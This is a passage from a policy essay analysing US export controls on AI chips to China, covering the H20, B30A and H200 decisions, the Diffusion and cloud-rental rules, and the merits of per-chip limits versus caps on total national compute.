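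IFP also argues that inference now matters for training, because developers use finished models to write training data and because models learn tasks by trial and error. In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. A separate American rule bans exports of chips destined for a Chinese supercomputer, and IFP calculated that the buyers could comply only by spreading the order over about 500 data centres. Nvidia soon disclosed that the American government had invoked this rule against the sales.

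The rules were also inconsistent, because BIS already restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own but not the same memory attached to a chip. IFP proposed either closing that gap or adding bandwidth to the limits, and BIS added bandwidth when it next rewrote the rules for China.

### A cap on whole countries

Limits on individual chips can't stop a buyer from accumulating many of them, or from buying through a third country. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended licensing to the whole world. The United States and 18 allies were largely exempt, and arms-embargoed countries such as China faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries could each receive 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027:

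790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), the export limits were meant to keep large clusters in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse. The cap strictly limited cluster size but would still have allowed large training runs. A country that pooled its whole quota could have performed about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 50% utilisation, roughly ten times the number used to train GPT-4.

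Small orders were exempt and did not count towards the national cap. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s. Thirty buyers ordering the maximum could have doubled a country's allowance in one year. Each could also have completed a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks, so the exemption made sense for a rule about frontier clusters but would be far too generous in a treaty like MIRI's.

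The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and took 18 months to replace it. That left open a way around the controls on China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that as those controls tightened in the early 2020s, South-East Asian countries became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because Chinese companies could rent chips there that they could not buy.

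The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the Diffusion rule. Under its main provision, described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China or other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s). The threshold also covers linked sites that work as one. Owners of chips already in place who serve such customers must apply within 90 days.

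The rentals in Malaysia described earlier, with about 2,400 chips, would exceed this limit. But in about five months, 750 H100s could still provide the 2.79 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3. A company could also rent 750 chips at each of many unlinked sites. Chips scattered this way would be poor for training one large model but adequate for inference, so the limit will probably restrain Chinese training more than Chinese AI services.

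### Half a chip at half the price

The argument over the B30A shows how little a limit on individual chips can achieve when buyers can purchase as many as they want. Nvidia proposed the B30A for China in 2025 as half of its flagship B300, with one logic die instead of two and half the memory. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) points out that the price was also expected to be about half. A buyer could connect twice as many B30As and get an equivalent training cluster for about 20% more.

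IFP puts the B30A at more than 12 times the H20's performance and 18 times the legal limit. The 18-fold figure uses the 1,600 TPP limit, which applies to dense chips. A chip with a die as large as the B30A's could legally reach almost 2,400 TPP, and the B30A has about 12 times that. The B30A's TPP is also based on 4-bit arithmetic. It is worth 1.9 H100s by TPP, but about 1.25 on the 8-bit measure used for most H100e figures.

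IFP then estimated how much compute American companies would gain in 2026 for each unit China gained. It assumed that American firms would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents, that three quarters of those not sold to China would go to American customers, and that China would make 167,000 of its own.

| Policy | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Ban, with no smuggling | 31 times |
| Ban, with 4% of American chips smuggled | 11 to 12 times |
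| B30A sales at Nvidia's earlier share of revenue from China | 4 times |
| Very large sales by all American chip firms | China ahead by 1.1 times |

The estimate of Chinese production has a limited effect on the advantage. Epoch AI's later forecast for Huawei, 880,000 H100e, is about 230,000 B300-equivalents by TPP. Using it lowers the advantage from 31 to 22 times under a perfect ban, but only from 4 to 3.9 times with B30A sales. Smuggling 4% of American output would lower the advantage under a ban by more than this revision does. Huawei would have to make about 4 million H100e a year, almost five times Epoch AI's forecast, to match the B30A sales.

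President Trump did not approve the B30A. A year later, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that the administration had never agreed to Blackwell sales.

### The case against selling the H200

In December 2025 Trump instead approved the H200, an older chip with the same TPP as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. The H200 also has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A would have had.

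McGuire argued that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself in a single year until at least 2028 or 2029. If four large Chinese companies split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, nearly three times as many as xAI's Colossus then had in H200-equivalents. His claim about production holds even in his aggressive case for 2027, in which China makes 4 million Ascend 950s, equivalent to only 2 million H100e. But the 3 million H200s were an assumption, and the rule BIS wrote the next month allowed far fewer.

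The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Only products already on sale in the United States qualify. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau seems to have based the limit on existing products rather than on an estimate of what China could safely have. The exporter must show that the sale won't make American customers wait longer for chips and that an independent American laboratory will test each shipment.

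The rule also caps the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau at half the TPP shipped to American customers since the product's launch. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this allows 787,000 to 1 million H200s. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* gives a licence limit of 75,000 chips, which would allow a similar total of 750,000 if it applies to each of the ten buyers.

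IFP calculated that a million H200s would provide about four times as much compute as China could make in 2026. This multiple is much more sensitive to the production forecast than the B30A comparison was.

| Forecast of Huawei's output in 2026 | H100e | A million H200s as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues: about 275,000 910Cs | 220,000 | 460% |
| Epoch AI: 1.5 million chips of several types | 880,000 | 114% |
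| McGuire's aggressive case: 2 million chips | 1.3 million | 77% |
| "A few million" 910Cs, taken as 3 million | 2.4 million | 42% |

IFP's figure therefore fits the lowest forecast. Under Epoch AI's forecast, the exports would roughly double what Huawei could supply, which is still a large effect. IFP also estimates that every 100,000 newly made H200s could use up the memory for 75,000 of the better B200s, so American buyers would lose 1.7 times as much compute as China gained. The exports would not cause this loss if they came from the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock in late 2025.

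### The case for selling it

Nvidia and administration officials argue that denying American chips to China creates a protected market for Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seem to have concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push for independence while the best American chips stayed off-limits. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express.

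Nvidia's figures are mostly financial. The Straits Times article *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* cites an estimate by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that China's AI chip market could reach $50 billion in the coming years. Colette Kress, the finance chief, warned that Chinese chipmakers could disrupt the global industry's structure in the long term.

A high production forecast apparently supported the decision to allow the sales. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), which opposed them, cites a prediction that output of the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Making three million chips would require 24 million stacks of HBM, nearly twice the total number of foreign stacks that Patel and colleagues think China ever obtained. Epoch AI expected output of 430,000 chips.

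But even if the forecast of 3 million chips is correct, exports would slow Huawei down only if it were short of customers. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's compute without displacing a Huawei chip. Huawei and its competitors raised their prices by 20 to 50% in 2026, which suggests that supply limited their sales.

The argument for sales is stronger in the long run. A million H200s at the reported $27,000 each would cost Chinese buyers $27 billion, more than twice the $12 billion Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026. If buyers' budgets were fixed, these purchases could deprive Huawei of money and engineering experience it needs to improve. If Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 came true, with 12 to 18 million H100e a year, a million H200s in 2026 would look like a small concession for delaying it. But nobody has published an estimate of how long the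 delay would be, and Beijing can replace Huawei's lost revenue with subsidies.

Beijing's actions have since undermined part of both arguments. McGuire thought its refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and IFP expected such restrictions to be short-lived. Yet China let in only about a tenth of the H200s that the American rule allowed, and some 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. The H200s that stayed out neither added to China's capacity nor kept Chinese buyers dependent on Nvidia. IFP was right that Beijing would protect Huawei's market whatever Washington sold. A supporter of sales can answer that Beijing learned to do so from the 2022 controls.

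### The rules in late 2026

By late November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, but the rule that allowed them was still in force.

| Chips or service | American rule |
|---|---|
| Data-centre chips below the 2023 limits | No licence on performance alone, but BIS can demand one for a particular use |
| H200, MI325X and weaker restricted chips, for China | Case-by-case licence, 25% duty, exports capped at half of American shipments |
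| Blackwell and newer chips, for China | Presumption of denial |
| Data centres renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence required worldwide |
| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates | Licence required, with exceptions for certain American or approved parties |

BIS also interprets its 2023 rule as already covering chips bought for a data centre whose main remote user is Chinese. A National Law Review article mocks this as a ban that had existed all along without anyone noticing. The interpretation could expose companies to penalties for rentals that they, and most analysts, had thought legal.

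Congress may reduce the administration's discretion. A House committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for a bill that would require a licence to export chips above one performance limit and bar countries such as China from getting chips above a higher one. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the bill would also let Congress block individual licences, and that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill.

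### Fixed, lagging and total limits

A fixed limit on chip performance is the easiest kind to enforce, because a laboratory can test a sample chip. Officials can also apply it without forecasting Chinese production. According to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, a bipartisan Senate bill from late 2025 would have frozen the permitted level for 30 months. But designers build chips to fit a fixed limit, as Nvidia did twice, and the limit doesn't restrict how many chips a country buys. It also becomes irrelevant once the country's own chips exceed it. Huawei's 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, five times what the 2023 limits allow.

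A lagging limit rises over time but keeps the buyer behind the best chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump has suggested China might get Blackwells in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If computing speed per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 a year, a buyer two years behind pays 1.7 to 2.9 times as much for the same compute. The higher price would hurt a company, but a state could pay it, as China already does for Huawei's hardware. A lag therefore makes compute more expensive without limiting the total amount a state can buy.

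Officials could instead tie the limit to China's own chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed allowing chips slightly better than the best ones China can produce at scale, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. Officials would have to judge which chips China really makes itself. If they counted the 910C, the H200 might qualify, because it is about 26% more powerful. But most 910Cs probably contain dies from Taiwan. If officials counted only the Ascend 950, with a TPP of about 8,000, the H200 would be twice as powerful and would not qualify. The approach also gives Beijing a reason to exaggerate its production, because China could import better chips if its own appeared to improve.

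A cap on total quantity directly limits an adversary's capacity, but officials then have to know how much the adversary already has. Moolenaar would also cap China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's. If the United States has 15 million H100e, three quarters of a world stock of 20 million, China's ceiling for the end of 2025 is 1.5 million. How much more can be exported under that ceiling depends on whose chips count toward China's total.

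| What counts as China's compute | H100e at the end of 2025 | Room under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's count, without smuggled or rented chips | 1.1 million | 400,000 |
| ChinaTalk's legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.37 million | 130,000 |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | None |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | None |

The amount of smuggling alone determines whether Nvidia could sell any chips, and the 90% interval for that amount is wider than the whole allowance. The cap would also rise quickly. If America's stock grew to 2.5 times its size in a year, China's cap would go from 1.5 million to 3.75 million H100e, which leaves room for well over a million imported chips even if Huawei produced as much as Epoch AI estimates. Such a cap would preserve an American lead, but it could not keep China below a fixed amount of training compute.

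I expect a cap on total computing power to restrain an adversary better than a limit on individual chips, because buyers can easily make up for weaker chips by connecting twice as many.

A cap counted in TPP ignores memory bandwidth, as the 2023 rule did. The Diffusion rule's 790 million TPP would have covered 50,000 H100s or about 334,000 H20s, and those H20s could together have matched the memory bandwidth of 400,000 H100s. To limit inference as well as training, officials would also need to cap total memory bandwidth.
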